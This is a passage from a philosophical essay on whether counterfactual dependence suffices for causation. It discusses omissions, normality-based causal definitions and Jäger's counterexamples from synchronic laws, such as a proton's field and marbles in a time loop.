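Billy saved Suzy's bomber by firing a shot that prevented an attack. The dependence principle also applies when the candidate cause is an omission rather than an action. Suppose a plant dies of thirst while its owner is away. The gardener, whose job was to water it, never came. The Queen didn't water it either. If either of them had watered it, the plant would have lived.

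Let G be 1 if the gardener waters the plant, Q be 1 if the Queen does, and P be 1 if the plant lives. The context sets G and Q to 0, and the equation for P is P = G ∨ Q.

| Intervention | G | Q | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| G ← 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Q ← 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The plant's death (P = 0) depends on both the gardener's omission and the Queen's, so by the dependence principle both caused it. Most people would blame the gardener, but blaming the Queen seems absurd. Jäger gives the even stranger example of Julius Caesar, who also failed to water the plant.

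The gardener and the Queen have the same role in the equations. Swapping the letters G and Q gives P = Q ∨ G, which is the same equation, and both variables are still 0. If one omission meets a condition on equations and values, the other therefore meets it too. This means the Halpern-Pearl definitions and Beckers's definitions must treat the two omissions alike. Hall's relation of production also treats them alike, but it excludes both. A definition needs further information to count only the gardener's omission as a cause.

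### Are omissions causes at all?

Helen Beebee and Michael Moore deny that omissions are ever causes. Part of the dispute is about what kind of thing a cause is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* explains that many philosophers take causes to be events, some take them to be facts, and those who use causal models often take them to be values of variables. It is hard to see how the Queen's not watering a plant could be an event, but a causal model can represent it as Q = 0, which is a value like any other.

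Someone who agrees with Beebee can keep a weaker principle. Jäger notes that defenders can require the first of the two events to be positive, meaning that something happened rather than failed to happen. This excludes the cases of the Queen and Caesar but keeps Billy's shot and the pulling of a trigger.

The restriction also helps with a problem about time. If the gardener had watered the plant at noon, he would have been walking towards it just before noon. So on Lewis's reading of counterfactuals, his location just before noon seems to depend on his not watering the plant at noon, and the unrestricted principle then implies that the omission caused his earlier location. Jäger, following Kadri Vihvelin, observes that omissions typically create this problem, because supposing that someone acted often settles what must have happened beforehand.

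But the restricted principle no longer implies that the gardener's neglect killed the plant, and those who say that omissions are never causes must deny that it did. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis extended his theory to absences because of cases like this one. The line between acting and omitting is also unclear. In *Graded Causation and Defaults*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2018) imagine an action hero who survives poison gas by holding her breath. Whether holding her breath saved her life should not depend on whether it counts as an act or as merely not breathing.

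### Accepting that the Queen was a cause

Lewis and Jonathan Schaffer count both omissions as causes. Schaffer thinks it is odd to mention the Queen but true that her omission caused the plant's death. Kroedel said the same about the bump in the street that led to Berta's death. People are selective about causes in other cases too. When asked what caused a forest fire, they mention the lightning and leave out the oxygen. Lewis called this "invidious discrimination" among causes and thought a theory of causation need not explain it.

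Thomas Blanchard and Schaffer add a psychological explanation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. When something abnormal happens, the normal alternative comes to mind automatically. We readily picture the gardener watering the plant, but not the Queen, so we overlook the dependence on her omission, although it is just as real.

Another objection is to the model itself. Hitchcock proposed in 2001 that a model should leave out possibilities we are not willing to take seriously, and the Queen's watering the plant is one of these. Without Q, the equation is P = G, and the gardener's omission is the only candidate cause. This protects the principle within models, because the Queen is no longer in the model. It doesn't protect the principle as a claim about the world, since it is still true that the plant would have lived if she had watered it. Hitchcock's rule also relies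 on our expectations, although it uses them to choose the model rather than to define causation.

### A condition on normality

Halpern and Hitchcock add expectations to the updated Halpern-Pearl definition by ordering worlds by how normal they are. A world is an assignment of values to the variables in the model. They write s ⪰ s′ when s is at least as normal as s′, and s ≻ s′ when it is strictly more normal. "Normal" can refer to what usually happens, to what morality or the law requires, or to how a heart or an engine ought to work. Some pairs of worlds may not be comparable.

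Under their new condition, if the effect fails to occur after we change the candidate cause and set the witness, the resulting world must be at least as normal as the actual one. The idea comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller, who found that when people imagine a different outcome, they tend to undo exceptional events and leave routine ones in place.

Listing the values of G, Q and P in that order, the actual world is (0, 0, 0). Because watering the plant is the gardener's job and not the Queen's, a natural ordering is:

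(1, 0, 1) ≻ (0, 0, 0) ≻ (0, 1, 1)

Changing the gardener's omission gives the first of these worlds, which is more normal than the actual one, so his omission is a cause. Changing the Queen's omission gives the last, which is less normal, so the test with an empty witness fails. Adding G to the witness doesn't help, because holding G at 0 gives the same abnormal world, and setting it to 1 keeps the plant alive even when the Queen does nothing, which violates condition (b) of the Halpern-Pearl definition. Her omission is therefore not a cause, although the plant's death depends on it.

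This violation of the dependence principle is deliberate, and it gives the result most people want for the Queen. But the same ordering gives the wrong result when the gardener waters the plant and it lives. The actual world is then (1, 0, 1), and the plant dies only in (0, 0, 0), which is less normal. The definition therefore doesn't count his watering as a cause of the plant's survival, although it would count his neglect as a cause of its death. Here the violation counts against the definition. Watering is a positive event with an obvious physical connection to the plant's survival, so even people who think dependence is too weak a test should call it a cause.

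Halpern and Hitchcock report a referee's similar worry that, under their definition, a typical event whose absence would be atypical could never be a cause. They welcome this result for oxygen. When a match starts a fire in ordinary air, their definition counts only the match as a cause, but in a laboratory chamber that normally contains no oxygen, it can count the oxygen too. This seems right as an account of what people would mention, but less convincing as an account of what made the fire burn, because the chemistry is the same in both places.

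Their framework can also represent several positions on omissions. In their own example, hot weather kills some flowers that a neighbour did not water. Everyone agrees that the flowers would have lived if the weather had been cool or the neighbour had watered them. The positions then correspond to different judgements about how normal it would have been for the neighbour to water them:

| Position | How normal is the world where the neighbour waters? | Is the neighbour's omission a cause? |
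|---|---|---|
| Omissions are never causes (Beebee, Moore) | Less normal than the actual world | No |
| Omissions are secondary causes (Dowe, Hall) | At least as normal as the actual world, but much less normal than one with cool weather | Yes, but a lesser one than the heat |
| Omissions are causes (Lewis, Schaffer) | About as normal as a world with cool weather | Yes, about equally with the heat |
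| It depends on the norms (McGrath) | At least as normal as the actual world if the neighbour had a duty to water, but not otherwise | Only if there was such a duty |

In this example, the dependence principle holds in every row of the table where the neighbour's watering would have been at least as normal as what happened. The table reproduces each side's answers but not always its reasons. Lewis thought that normality was irrelevant, not that it was normal for strangers to water other people's flowers.

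### Ranking causes

Halpern and Hitchcock also use normality to rank causes. For each cause, they take the most normal world that passes the test, and the more normal that world is, the higher the cause ranks. They point out that definitions with a similar structure could use the same ranking. If we apply it to the original or updated Halpern-Pearl definition without the new condition, the gardener's omission and the Queen's are both causes, but the gardener's ranks higher. This version satisfies the dependence principle, because a low rank doesn't stop an event from being a cause. It also makes the gardener's watering a cause of the plant's survival.

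Ranking also works for long causal chains. In Halpern and Hitchcock's account of the Irish case *Regina v. Faulkner* (1877), a lit match on a ship ignited a cask of rum. The ship burned, its insurer lost a large sum, and a ruined insurance executive killed himself. His widow sued, and the court held that the negligent lighting of the match was not a legal cause of his death. The suicide depended on the match only because there was rum nearby, the fire could spread, the ship was insured and the executive was unstable. Halpern and Hitchcock treat all four conditions as atypical. The match and the insurer's loss are both causes of the suicide, but the loss ranks higher because it required only one of these conditions, the executive's instability.

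Experimental evidence suggests that people's judgements are comparative in this way. Participants in a study by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser (2008) read about a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors must buy their own. One morning Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen. Later the receptionist needs to write down an important message and has no pens left. Each participant rated either the statement that Professor Smith caused the problem or the statement that the assistant did, from −3 (completely disagree) to +3 (completely agree). The average rating was 2.2 for the professor and −1.2 for the assistant.

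The problem depended on each action, so by the dependence principle each was a cause. The receptionist runs out of pens only if both people take one, and the plant dies only if both people fail to water it, so the two cases have the same equation once we relabel the values. But the experiment is about actions, so we need a further assumption to apply its result to omissions. Also, someone who denies that the assistant "caused the problem" may mean that the assistant was not to blame, or was not the main cause, and the assistant could still be a cause in either case.

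Justin Sytsma, Jonathan Livengood and David Rose repeated the study in 2010, using a scale from 1 to 7. The professor's average was 4.05 and the assistant's was 2.51. In a version where professors were allowed to take pens, the professor's average fell to 3.0 and the assistant's rose to 3.53, although nothing about the assistant had changed.

Ranking explains this rise, because making the professor's action permissible weakens the cause that competes with the assistant's action. The condition on normality does not explain it. To decide whether the assistant was a cause, we compare the actual world with one in which only the professor takes a pen. The professor takes one in both, so the rule about professors should not affect the comparison. These results therefore support using norms to choose among causes more than they support using norms to exclude some of them.

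Besides duty, the stability of each dependence may explain part of the difference between the gardener and the Queen. The death depends on the gardener's omission as long as the Queen stays away, which she nearly always does. It depends on the Queen's omission only when the gardener fails to come, which is rare if he is reliable. The first dependence is more stable, and Woodward uses stability to explain similar judgements about double prevention. The Brains Blog's *Invariance and Causation by Absence* (2021) suggests separating the effects of stability and normality, and notes that both could help people find good targets for intervention. If the gardener almost never did his paid work, the two dependences would be about equally stable. He would still seem more of a cause than the Queen, which suggests that duty matters too.

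### Comparing an event only with its default

Peter Menzies's 2004 theory uses normality differently. As Jäger describes it, the theory tests for dependence by comparing a candidate cause only with its default alternative. If the gardener's default is to water the plant, his omission is a cause, because the plant would have lived had he followed the default. The Queen's default is to do nothing, which is what she did, so her omission has no default alternative to be compared with. The theory therefore does not count her omission as a cause, which violates the dependence principle.

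The principle can fail under this test even when nobody omits anything. Suppose the left-hand track is the default for the train that arrives by the right-hand track but could have broken down. By the principle, taking the right-hand track caused the arrival, because the train would not have arrived if it had broken down. The test compares the right-hand track only with the left, and the train would have arrived by either, so taking the right-hand track does not count as a cause. Many people will prefer this answer, though a contrastive theorist can reach it without treating either track as the default.

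The gardener case raises the same problem for the test as for the condition on normality. Only one of his two options can be the default. If the default is watering, watering the plant never causes it to live, and if the default is doing nothing, neglecting the plant never causes it to die. Yet the same gardener's watering seems to cause the plant to live on one day, and his neglect seems to cause it to die on another. A defender could let the default change with the day or the question, but would need a reason for the change other than getting the right answer.

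Menzies does not share Beebee's view that absences are never causes. In a later paper, *A Structural Equations Account of Negative Causation*, Menzies (2006) proposes a single theory of causation by absences and by events, and argues against treating the two as fundamentally different kinds.

### Self-contained networks

In *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason*, Hitchcock (2007) uses defaults to say when dependence is a reliable guide to causation. A variable's default value is the one we would expect if nothing intervened, and its other values are deviant. In Newtonian physics, for example, an object keeps its velocity unless a force acts on it. The default for a person is usually to do nothing and to stay alive, but the default for Lazarus is to stay dead because he is already dead when his story begins.

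The network connecting X to Y contains both variables and every variable on a path of arrows from X to Y. It is self-contained if each variable in it takes a default value whenever all its parents in the network do, with any parents outside the network keeping their actual values. We then never have to look outside the network to explain a deviant event in it. Hitchcock's main claim is that in a self-contained network, X = x causes Y = y if and only if Y = y depends on X = x.

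Suppose an assassin poisons someone's coffee. A bodyguard has an antidote but does not use it, and the victim dies. The death depends on both the poisoning and the bodyguard's inaction. The network from the poisoning to the death is self-contained because the victim lives without the poison, so the poisoning is a cause. The network from the bodyguard to the death is not self-contained. The bodyguard's default is to do nothing, yet the victim dies, and we can't explain this without mentioning the poison, which is outside the network.

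Hitchcock calls the second dependence "parasitic", because the bodyguard's inaction matters only if someone has poisoned the coffee. He leaves open whether it is causation, as he does for double prevention and for background conditions such as the victim's normal digestion. He says that his account does not endorse the dependence principle, which holds that dependence is always sufficient for causation. But the account doesn't violate the principle either, so someone could accept both.

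What the theory implies about the plant depends on the defaults:

- If doing nothing is the default for both people and living is the default for the plant, neither network is self-contained. Both dependences are parasitic, and the theory leaves both cases open.
- If doing nothing is the default for both people but an unwatered plant's default is to die, both networks are self-contained and both omissions are causes.
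- If watering is the gardener's default, doing nothing is the Queen's, and living is the plant's, only the gardener's network is self-contained. His omission is a cause, and the theory leaves the Queen's open.

Only the third choice distinguishes the gardener from the Queen, and it relies on the gardener's duties. Hitchcock's rule of thumb that staying still is the default for human actions favours one of the first two.

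Defaults help Hitchcock more in the case of the boulder. His 2001 definition made the boulder's fall a cause of the hiker's survival once the model included a variable for whether the boulder was a metre from the hiker's head. His new theory avoids this result. If the boulder doesn't fall, it never comes near the hiker, and the hiker survives without ducking. These are all defaults, so the network is self-contained. The hiker's survival does not depend on the boulder's fall, so on this theory the fall was not a cause.

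### Gallow's model-invariant theory

*Causation, Production, and Dependence* (Gallow 2018) also relies on defaults, but mainly to decide what counts as a cause when there is no dependence. Gallow wants a theory whose verdicts stay the same when we remove an inessential variable from a model. In this theory, a chain of dependences can make one event a cause of another only if the first and last events are both deviant and their alternatives are defaults. (Paths that divide and rejoin must meet a further condition.) The boulder's fall is deviant, but the hiker's survival is a default, so the chain through his ducking does not make the fall a cause of his survival.

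When either the candidate cause or the effect is a default, Gallow requires the effect to depend on the cause in the model as a whole. Gallow also assumes, provisionally, that such dependence is sufficient for causation, while noting that some philosophers doubt this because of omissions. Under this assumption, the theory satisfies the dependence principle and implies that the gardener's omission and the Queen's are both causes, whatever the gardener's duties were.

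Gallow's defaults do exclude some other omissions. Suppose the engineer leaves the railway switch alone, and the train arrives by the left-hand track. L. A. Paul and Hall suggest that an omission with this structure can be a cause, because acting would have interrupted the process that actually led to the effect. Gallow replies that the omission affects only the route. The arrival does not depend on the omission, so the dependence principle does not imply that the omission is a cause either.

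### Should causation depend on expectations?

The main objection to norm-based definitions is that causation should not depend on what people expect of each other. If a new law required the Queen to water the plant, her omission could become a cause of its death under Halpern and Hitchcock's condition, even if the plant, the soil and everyone's movements stayed the same. Halpern and Hitchcock list several forms of this worry, namely that their account might make causation subjective, dependent on social conventions and values, different in different conversations, and vague.

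They accept that actual causation has these features on their account, but think we should look for objectivity in the equations instead. Once we have chosen suitable variables, there is an objective fact about which equations are correct, and the ordering of worlds does not change what would have happened under any intervention. We use claims about actual causation for the more specialised purpose of assigning responsibility after the event or identifying what we should change next time. It makes sense for norms to matter to that, since the gardener is the person to speak to if we want the next plant to live.

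This is a reasonable defence of consulting norms at some stage, but it does not show that they belong in the definition of a cause. When we decide whether to hold the gardener responsible, we can ask whether he had a duty to water the plant, and separately whether his failure to water it caused its death. If the second answer already depends on the first, we count the same duty twice. And with a rule like "don't cause problems", as Halpern and Hitchcock acknowledge, we have to know what someone caused before we can tell whether they broke it.

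Livengood put a further difficulty to Halpern and Hitchcock. Suppose a neighbour promises to water the flowers but is so unreliable that nobody expects it. Could people escape responsibility by building a reputation for negligence? Halpern and Hitchcock guess that the neighbour would be just as much to blame, but that people might be less willing to call the omission a cause, because they would assign some of the causal responsibility to the owner for choosing such a neighbour. If so, the neighbour's duty counts towards calling the omission a cause and the low expectation counts against it, and a definition needs a rule for combining the two.

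Halpern and Hitchcock also suggest that people who dislike subjective norms could use more objective defaults, such as the state a system starts in or the way it develops when nothing disturbs it. These defaults would answer the objection, but they would not distinguish the gardener from the Queen, since both start out away from the plant and stay away if nothing disturbs them. To distinguish them, we have to mention the gardener's job or habits.

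## The proton and its electric field: dependence through laws that relate simultaneous events

A defender of the dependence principle who doubts that the Queen killed the plant can restrict the principle to positive causes. Several other restrictions each answer a different problem. Jäger grants them all but argues that the principle about the world is still false, because some laws of nature make one event depend on another that did not cause it. His paper is an undated manuscript that cites work from 2024. It is not on his January 2025 list of publications and seems to have no published replies yet.

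### The weakened principle

Suppose you greet your neighbour loudly, and she jumps. If you hadn't greeted her, she wouldn't have jumped, so by the principle your greeting her caused her to jump. But a quiet greeting wouldn't have startled her, and some philosophers conclude that only your greeting her loudly was a cause. A defender can reply that both were causes, and that people who ask for a cause usually want the more specific one. If that reply fails, the defender can restrict the principle to proportional events, which include the details that mattered to the effect and no others.

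Lewis allowed a short transition before a supposed change, which Jonathan Bennett called a ramp, and this creates another problem. Someone throws a ball at you and you catch it. If you had missed it, something would have been different slightly earlier, such as the throw or the wind, though your catch caused neither. Lewis replied that nothing in particular would have had to be different. This works for each condition taken singly. The wind, for example, might have been the same, because you might have missed the ball for another reason.

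In 1995 Vihvelin pointed out that the reply does not work for very detailed events. Everything that happened in the second before the catch can be treated as one event. If you had missed the ball, something in that second would have been different, so this event would not have occurred. The principle therefore implies that your catch caused this earlier event. Defenders can avoid this result by excluding what Lewis called fragile events, which are specified in so much detail that they could very easily have failed to occur.

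Alternatively, they can drop the transition. In Luke Glynn's 2013 theory, the past stays as it was and the change happens all at once, by a miracle if necessary. But sudden changes have side effects. Suppose you are on a bus in heavy traffic and will be late for a meeting, though you would have been on time by bicycle. If a miracle instantly moved you from the bus to a bicycle, you might be so startled that you crashed. Glynn therefore lets us add suppositions about the same moment, such as that you are calm.

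Some philosophers think that we should never suppose a violation of law. If the laws are deterministic and have no exceptions, any change today requires the past to have been different at every earlier time, at least microscopically. The principle would then make today's events causes of the distant past. Most defenders avoid this problem by allowing small violations, as Lewis does.

Finally, the cause must be an event that could have failed to occur. A region of space, for example, could not have failed to be identical to itself. On Lewis's theory, any conditional that begins with an impossible supposition is true, including "if this region had not been identical to itself, the Big Bang would not have happened". Without this restriction, the region's being identical to itself would count as a cause of the Big Bang.

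The principle that survives all this still covers thrown rocks, poisonings and most other standard examples of causation.

### The mirror world

Newton's second law, like most familiar laws of motion, relates the state of a system at one time to its state at later times. Jäger calls such laws diachronic. A synchronic law relates distinct events at the same time. In his first example of a synchronic law, adapted from John Hawthorne, a world has two halves, and it is a law that each half is always a mirror image of the other. Objects within each half also obey Newton's laws. When you clap your hands, so does your double in the other half.

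Given the mirror law, if you had not clapped, your double would not have clapped either. The dependence principle therefore implies that your clap caused your double's. But earlier events in your double's half, such as nerve signals and muscle movements, fully caused your double's clap, and yours seems to have contributed nothing.

One objection is that the mirror law could not be a law. If the two halves started out symmetrical, Newton's laws would keep them symmetrical, so the symmetry might be an accident of how the world began. Jäger replies that the conditional about the claps would still sound true. That is doubtful, because if the symmetry were an accident, a small violation of law in your half would break it, and by Lewis's standard your double would clap alone.

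One could also insist that a real mirror law would have to work by causation at a distance. But because the situation is symmetrical, each clap would then cause the other, and each would also have a complete set of causes in its own half. Others distrust such far-fetched examples. Jäger notes that much influential philosophy relies on equally strange ones, but his next case uses a law from physics textbooks.

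### The proton

Imagine a world that contains one stationary proton and its electric field. Maxwell's laws of electromagnetism hold there, including Gauss's law:

Φ = Q / ε₀

Φ is the electric flux through a closed surface, which is how much of the field points outwards through it minus how much points inwards. Q is the total charge inside the surface at that time, and ε₀ is a constant. The proton's field weakens with the square of the distance, while the area of a sphere grows with the square of its radius, so the flux is the same through every sphere centred on the proton.

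Let x be the proton's location and t some time. Let S be a sphere around x with a radius of one million kilometres, and consider the flux through it one second after t. In one second, light travels only about 300,000 kilometres. Jäger reasons as follows:

1. If the proton had not been at x at t, there would have been no charge anywhere at t.
2. Charge is conserved, so there would still have been no charge one second later.
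3. By Gauss's law, the flux through S would then have been zero.

The flux through S was in fact positive, so it depends on the proton's presence at x at t, one second earlier. The dependence principle therefore implies that the proton's presence there caused the flux. But an influence from x would have had to travel faster than light to reach S in time.

To turn this into a counterexample, Jäger needs four premises:

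- The two events are suitable. They occur in separate regions, they could have failed to occur, and they are neither too detailed nor out of proportion to each other.
- The flux depends on the proton's presence, as the three steps above are meant to show.
- The imagined world is possible.
- The proton's presence at t did not cause the flux.

The first premise is plausible, since a theory of causation should apply to the positions of particles and the strengths of fields. The third premise faces an objection from philosophers who take the laws of nature to be the summary of what happens that best balances simplicity and detail. One proton and its field are so simple that Maxwell's laws would be a needlessly complicated summary of them. Jäger solves this by adding complex electrical systems very far away, which make Maxwell's laws the best summary without affecting the argument.

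The fourth premise agrees with standard textbooks, according to which a charge affects other things only after light has had time to reach them. Also, the earlier state of the field around S determined the flux. The case resembles the barometer and the storm, because the proton's earlier presence explains both why it was at x at t and why there was a field at S. Holding the past fixed avoided a false result with the barometer, but it does not help here, because Gauss's law links the proton to the distant field without any reasoning about the past.

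### Would the distant field have been different?

Most of the dispute concerns the second premise. On one natural view, if the proton vanished, the change in the field would spread outwards from x at the speed of light, so the field at S would be unaffected one second later. Gauss's law would then be false at every time after t, because there would be a field with no charge to account for it. Jäger's alternative also requires an infinite violation, since the field has to change at every distance at once. But that violation is over by the time the supposed change is complete, as Lewis and Glynn require, whereas the first lasts forever.

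Moreover, Maxwell's remaining laws do not predict a spreading change. With no charges, there are no electric currents, and in suitable units the two laws that describe how the fields change are:

curl E = −∂B/∂t

curl B = ∂E/∂t

E is the electric field, B is the magnetic field, and the curl of a field measures how much it circulates around a point. A field that points straight out from a centre does not circulate, so curl E is zero. The magnetic field starts at zero, and by the first equation it stays there. Curl B is then zero too, so by the second equation the electric field never changes. If we suspend Gauss's law, the proton's field therefore stays where it is after the proton has gone.

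A defender might accept this result, since the flux through S would then not depend on the proton. But almost no other part of the field would depend on the proton either, at any later time, even in places that light from x could reach. It would then be hard to explain in terms of dependence how the proton's presence at t caused the later field around it. Theorists usually attribute such missing dependence to preemption or overdetermination, but nothing else in this world could have produced the field.

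The idea that the distant field would have stayed the same is somewhat intuitive. Pearson (2026), in the abstract of a talk, imagines Colin and Frank in causally isolated offices. Colin's fair coin lands heads, and Frank does not scratch his nose. It seems that if Frank had scratched it, the coin would still have landed heads. This suggests a general rule that if causally independent mechanisms settle two facts, changing one would leave the other as it was. Pearson argues from considerations about chance that the rule is false, and that it seems true because we often, but not always, hold causally independent facts fixed. Even if the rule were true, it would not help someone who wants to explain causation by counterfactuals, because to apply it we must already know which facts are causally independent.

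Someone who rejects step 1 is harder to answer. If the proton had not been at x, perhaps it would have been a little to one side but still inside S, so the flux would have been the same. Or perhaps a thin shell of positive charge would have been expanding from x at the speed of light. By Gauss's law there would then be no field inside the shell and an unchanged field outside it, including at S. Both worlds leave the distant field as it was, so by Lewis's standard they are plausibly closer to the actual world than one without any charge.

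Jäger replies that these worlds would give him another counterexample. If there would have been charge elsewhere at t had the proton not been at x, then the absence of charge everywhere outside x depends on the proton's being at x. The principle therefore implies that the proton caused the rest of space to be free of charge at t, which again requires an influence faster than light.

This second counterexample is weaker than the first. If the proton would have been somewhere else, only its absence from other places depends on its being at x. Being in one place implies not being in another, so a defender can say that these events are not distinct. That answer does not cover the shell, since the proton's being at x does not imply that there is no shell. But the defender could require the effect, as well as the cause, to be positive. The principle would still imply that Billy's shot caused the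 target to explode, though not that it caused Enemy's failure to attack. The proton case therefore relies on a claim about what would have replaced the proton, which a defender can reasonably dispute.

### Marbles in a time loop

Both events are positive in Jäger's other main example. It describes a world where marbles are either grey or white and keep their colour until they collide. Colliding marbles fuse into a single marble, which is white if an odd number of them were white and grey otherwise. The world also contains a wormhole with one mouth at an earlier time and one at a later time. A marble that enters the later mouth comes out of the earlier one.

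Two white marbles approach from the left and the right. A grey marble comes out of the earlier mouth, and all three collide. Two of them are white, an even number, so the new marble is grey. It enters the later mouth, travels back in time, and comes out of the earlier mouth as the grey marble in the collision.

Let L and R be the colours of the left and right marbles at a time t before the collision, and M the colour of the middle marble, with 1 for white and 0 for grey. The marble that results from the collision is also the middle marble, so:

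M = L ⊕ R ⊕ M

The right-hand side is 1 if an odd number of the three values are 1, and 0 otherwise. Only four of the eight combinations of colours satisfy the equation:

| Left (L) | Right (R) | Middle (M) | White marbles in the collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | White | White | Three, so the new marble is white |
| White | White | Grey | Two, so the new marble is grey |
| Grey | Grey | White | One, so the new marble is white |
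| Grey | Grey | Grey | None, so the new marble is grey |

L and R are equal in every row. If they differed, the equation would become M = 1 ⊕ M, and the middle marble would have to be the opposite colour from itself. So the fusion rule and the time loop together produce a synchronic law that the left and right marbles have the same colour. If the left marble had been grey at t, the right marble would have been grey too. The dependence principle therefore implies that the left marble's being white caused the right marble to be white at the same moment, though nothing passed between them.

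Jäger supports the conditional with three claims. If the left marble had been grey, all the marbles would have had the same positions and speeds at t, the fusion rule would still have held, and the wormhole would still have been there. The first claim is plausible because colour does not affect motion in this world. The other two follow from the usual ban on supposing that laws are violated after the supposed change. Theories of dependence need this ban for ordinary cases. For example, in 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov prevented a nuclear war by judging a missile warning to be a false alarm. If we could suppose later violations, we could suppose that a launch signal would have vanished in the wire, and peace would no longer have depended on his judgement. A defender could say that the ban was never meant for worlds with time loops, but Jäger sees no principled way to lift it for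 the marbles and keep it for Petrov's case.

One could also deny that time loops are possible. Jäger's main evidence that they are possible is that some detailed, well-understood models of spacetime, such as the one Kurt Gödel published in 1949, contain them. A familiar worry is that a time traveller both could and could not kill their own infant self. Lewis answered in 1976 that the meaning of "can" depends on which facts we consider. The traveller can kill the infant in the sense of having a loaded gun and good aim, but cannot given that the infant survived. Another worry is that nothing outside the loop explains the middle marble's colour, which could be grey or white when the other two are white. This is strange, but the results of chance processes may also lack explanations, and they are possible.

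To show that the left marble's colour did not cause the right marble's, Jäger uses a weak form of Hall's Intrinsicness thesis, on which two worlds with the same laws and exactly the same history up to some time also have the same causal relations among events up to that time. In a world with the same history until just after t but no time loop, the left marble's colour plainly does not cause the right marble's, so it does not do so in the original world either. Hall's own thesis requires only that the process leading to the effect be the same, which gives the wrong result when a switch can send current to a lamp along either of two cables. Leaving the switch on one cable causes the lamp to light if the other cable is broken but not if both work, even though the current flows the same way in both cases. Jäger's version avoids this result because it requires the complete histories to match,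 including the state of the unused cable.

Kment's reasoning about the chalky cake, which is the best argument for the principle, helps to explain why the principle fails in these cases. The reasoning applies only if we can change one event and leave everything else at that time as it was. Here we cannot do that without breaking the synchronic law. For example, we cannot turn the left marble grey and leave the right one white, or stop your clap and leave your double's as it was.

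### Theories that use causal models

Lewis's 1973 theory implies the principle about the world, so Jäger's cases count against it directly. Jäger makes the same objection to Hall's 2007 theory, which says that an event is a cause if the effect depends on it either in the actual situation or in a simplified one where some things have returned to their default states.

For theories that use causal models, Jäger needs his theorem that if dependence along a path of arrows in an adequate model is enough for causation, then so is dependence in the world. A model is adequate only if its equations exactly match the counterfactuals about its variables. The proof also assumes that, under any supposition, a given claim either would be true or would be false. Lewis rejected this assumption because he allowed ties between equally close worlds. The assumption is natural for causal models without loops,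 since every intervention in such a model has exactly one result.

Suppose that Y = y would not have occurred without X = x, and that some adequate model without loops contains both variables. In the first of the proof's two parts, Jäger shows that a path of arrows leads from X to Y. In a model with only these two variables, the equation for Y must include X, because it has to match the counterfactuals. When we add another variable to an adequate model, each existing arrow either stays or becomes a path through the new variable, so a path from X to Y remains.

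The second part shows that the model gives the correct result when we intervene on X. He removes the other variables one at a time, replacing each with its equation if it has inputs in the model and with its actual value if it has none. Neither kind of replacement changes the model's predictions about X and Y or makes the model inadequate. Once only X and Y remain, the equation for Y just states what would happen for each value of X. So Y = y depends on X = x in the original model too, and if such dependence is enough for causation, X = x caused Y = y.

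Let P be 1 if the proton is at x at t, and let E be 1 if the flux through S is positive a second later. If Jäger is right about the counterfactuals, an adequate model with just these variables must contain the equation E = P. The Halpern-Pearl definitions then make the proton's presence a cause of the flux. Adding variables does not change this result, because the theorem applies to adequate models of any size. Menzies's test, which compares an event only with its default, gives the same result, since the absence of a proton is plausibly the default.

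The theorem does not apply to the marble case, because adequate models of a time loop contain loops. Jäger instead checks a four-variable model and finds that R = L is one of its equations, so the left marble's colour again counts as a cause of the right marble's.

### Two restrictions that do not help

The principle still fails if we require the effect to come late enough after the cause for light to travel between them. Suppose a device at S measures the field there one second after t and prints "positive" on a piece of paper, which stays at S. Light leaving x at t reaches S a little over three seconds later, so the paper meets the new requirement four seconds after t. If the proton had not been at x, the device would have found no field and printed "zero", and the paper would still read "zero" four seconds after t. The principle therefore still counts the proton's presence at t as a cause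 of what the paper says, although the device finished printing before anything leaving x at t could reach it.

(Zero flux does not strictly imply that there is no field at the device, because a field can enter a sphere on one side and leave on the other. Jäger's solution is to put a device at every point on S, so that at least one of them would have given a different reading.)

Synchronic laws often produce dependence in both directions, as when each marble's colour depends on the other's, so another possible repair is to require that the cause not also depend on the effect. The piece of paper is a counterexample to this repair too. If it had not read "positive" four seconds after t, the proton would still have been at x at t, and something else would have happened, such as the ink smearing. The standard reading does not allow us to reason backwards in time and conclude that the proton would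 have been missing. The dependence therefore runs in only one direction, as the repair requires, but the proton still did not cause the paper to read "positive".

### Taking the equations as causal

A theorist can avoid Jäger's theorem by taking the equations in a model to describe causal connections from the start, not counterfactuals. Let U be 1 if the proton was at x well before t. Its earlier presence caused both its presence at t and the field at S, so the causal equations are:

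P = U

E = U

The actual value of U is 1. If we set P to 0, E is still 1, so the flux does not depend on the proton's presence at t, and the model-relative principle does not imply that this presence is a cause. This is the right result, so the case does not refute the model-relative principle.

However, the model allows P = 0 and E = 1 together, which breaks Gauss's law. In *Causal Models with Constraints*, Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock (2023) include non-causal connections by adding to the ordinary equations a list of constraints that every solution must satisfy. In one example, TC and TF are the same temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit, with the constraint TF = 1.8TC + 32. A patient suffers heatstroke if TC is at least 40. The actual temperature is 35 °C, or 95 °F. If we set TF to 104, the equation for TC still gives 35, and no solution satisfies the constraint. We first have to disconnect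 TC from its equation. The constraint then makes TC 40, and the patient suffers heatstroke.

Their examples are units, sums and coordinates rather than laws of nature, but we could treat Gauss's law in the same way by adding the constraint E = P. Setting P to 0 then has no solution unless we disconnect E from its equation, in which case E becomes 0 and the unwanted dependence returns. Even without any disconnecting, setting TC to 40 changes TF to 104, although the temperature in Celsius does not cause the temperature in Fahrenheit. Requiring events to be distinct excludes the two temperatures, but not the proton and the distant flux. To exclude those as well, the dependence principle has to be restricted in such models to dependence that comes from the causal equations.

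This makes it impossible to reduce causation to counterfactuals alone. If Jäger is right, "without the proton there would have been no flux" is just as true as "without Suzy's throw the window would have survived". We therefore need another reason to give the second an equation and treat the first as a constraint, and the natural one is that only the second describes causation. Once we have the equations, we can still use *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* or the Halpern-Pearl definitions to identify which events were actual causes. Woodward would lose little, because he never offered his interventionist theory as a reduction. But Lewis wanted to explain what causation is in terms that do not mention it, so the problem is serious for him. Jäger thinks that a successful reduction would have to separate dependence that comes from diachronic laws from dependence that comes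 from synchronic ones, and he leaves open how to do so.

### Headaches and brain states

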